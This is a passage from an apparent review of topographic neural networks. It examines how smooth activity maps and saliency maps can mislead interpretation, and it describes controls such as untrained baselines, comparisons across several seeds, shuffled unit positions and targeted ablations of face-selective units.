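Cohen and Gilmore built spatial structure into small image networks with their fixed rule based on the Game of Life. In their fully connected network, every hidden layer is a grid that lines up with the pixels of the image. With the rule, activity in the first layers formed smooth shapes that resembled the digit, while without it the activity looked like random speckle. But most of the ten rules they compared made the maps much smoother, and so did blurring each layer's output, so smoothness is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

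Cohen and Gilmore's saliency maps show how such structure can mislead. A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the score of the correct class. With the rule, these pixels lay mainly on the digit, which made it look as if the network relied on the digit to classify the image. They tested this by replacing pixels with noise, either on the digit or on an equal area of background.

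| Network | Accuracy with noise on the digit | Accuracy with noise on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with the rule | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Convolutional, with the rule | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, without the rule | 74.4% | 67.0% |

The fully connected network depended more on the background than on the digit, even though its saliency map mostly highlighted the area near the digit's strokes. The saliency vanished when Cohen and Gilmore blocked the gradient that passes directly through the rule. The map had shown where the rule itself is sensitive, which is mostly near those strokes.

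The convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, passed the test. It relied on the digit, and blocking the rule's gradient did not move its saliency elsewhere. Some of this localization existed before training. With the rule, saliency per pixel was about 8 times as high on the digit as on the background before training and about 13 times as high afterward. Without the rule, the ratio fell from about 12 to about 3. The rule had mainly kept training from weakening the network's focus on the digit, though a comparison of only the trained networks could suggest that the rule had created it.

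The rule lowered accuracy by up to five percentage points in the fully connected network. Cohen has a pending patent application on the method and so has a commercial interest in the results.

### Controls for artifacts

Smoothing creates clusters by itself, so a map needs to be compared with a baseline processed the same way. If a row of units has independent random values and each value is replaced by the average of itself and its two neighbours, adjacent averages share two of their three values. Their correlation is therefore 2/3, even though the original values were uncorrelated.

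Rathi and colleagues smoothed their maps to imitate a brain scanner, which records many neurons at once. Smoothing raised Moran's I, a measure of spatial clustering, from 0.48 to 0.81 in TopoLM and from 0.11 to 0.60 in the model without a map. A reader who saw only the smoothed score would think the model without a map had strong clusters.

The units in a cluster should also have a reliable preference. When Rathi and colleagues tested Topoformer with verbs and nouns, its maps were smooth even before any smoothing was applied (Moran's I of about 0.6 to 0.66). Yet only 11% of units had a statistically significant preference in one set of words, and none did in the other. Local connections can arrange even meaningless differences into tidy areas. Deb and colleagues guard against a related error by showing maps from an untrained network and an ordinary trained one beside those of TopoNets.

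Training with several seeds shows which relations on a map recur. The exact position of a face area is arbitrary, but if it lies next to a body area in every run, that is unlikely to be an accident. Agreement between seeds also needs to be compared with an untrained baseline. Under one of Cohen and Gilmore's rules, activity maps from different seeds had a correlation of 0.95 in the deeper layers after training, up from 0.91 before. Under their preferred rule, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.83, so most of the agreement under that rule came from learning.

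Changing the grid can expose structure that comes from the layout. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the units' positions separately in each layer, because otherwise the model lowered its spatial loss by passing the same pattern from layer to layer. Someone interpreting the model could have mistaken those matching maps for a series of related processing steps. The neighbourhood size is also worth varying. Rathi and colleagues report that it had little effect on their measures of clustering, but in Cohen and Gilmore's fully connected network, a wider neighbourhood made the shared patterns coarser, which suggests that the neighbourhood rule set their scale.

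Causal tests show whether an area's label describes what the area does. In Topo-Omni, the label "face" was accurate for the group of units tested. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the 10% of units in the model's vision layers that were most selective for faces, the model almost completely lost its ability to identify faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Suppressing the units for those other categories had little effect on face identification.

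This does not yet show that the map matters, because AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units by their responses. They acknowledge that researchers can run similar tests on models without a map. To test the map itself, researchers could suppress a compact patch, then the same number of equally selective units scattered across the sheet. If the effects were the same, the map would have made the group easier to find without changing what its units do.
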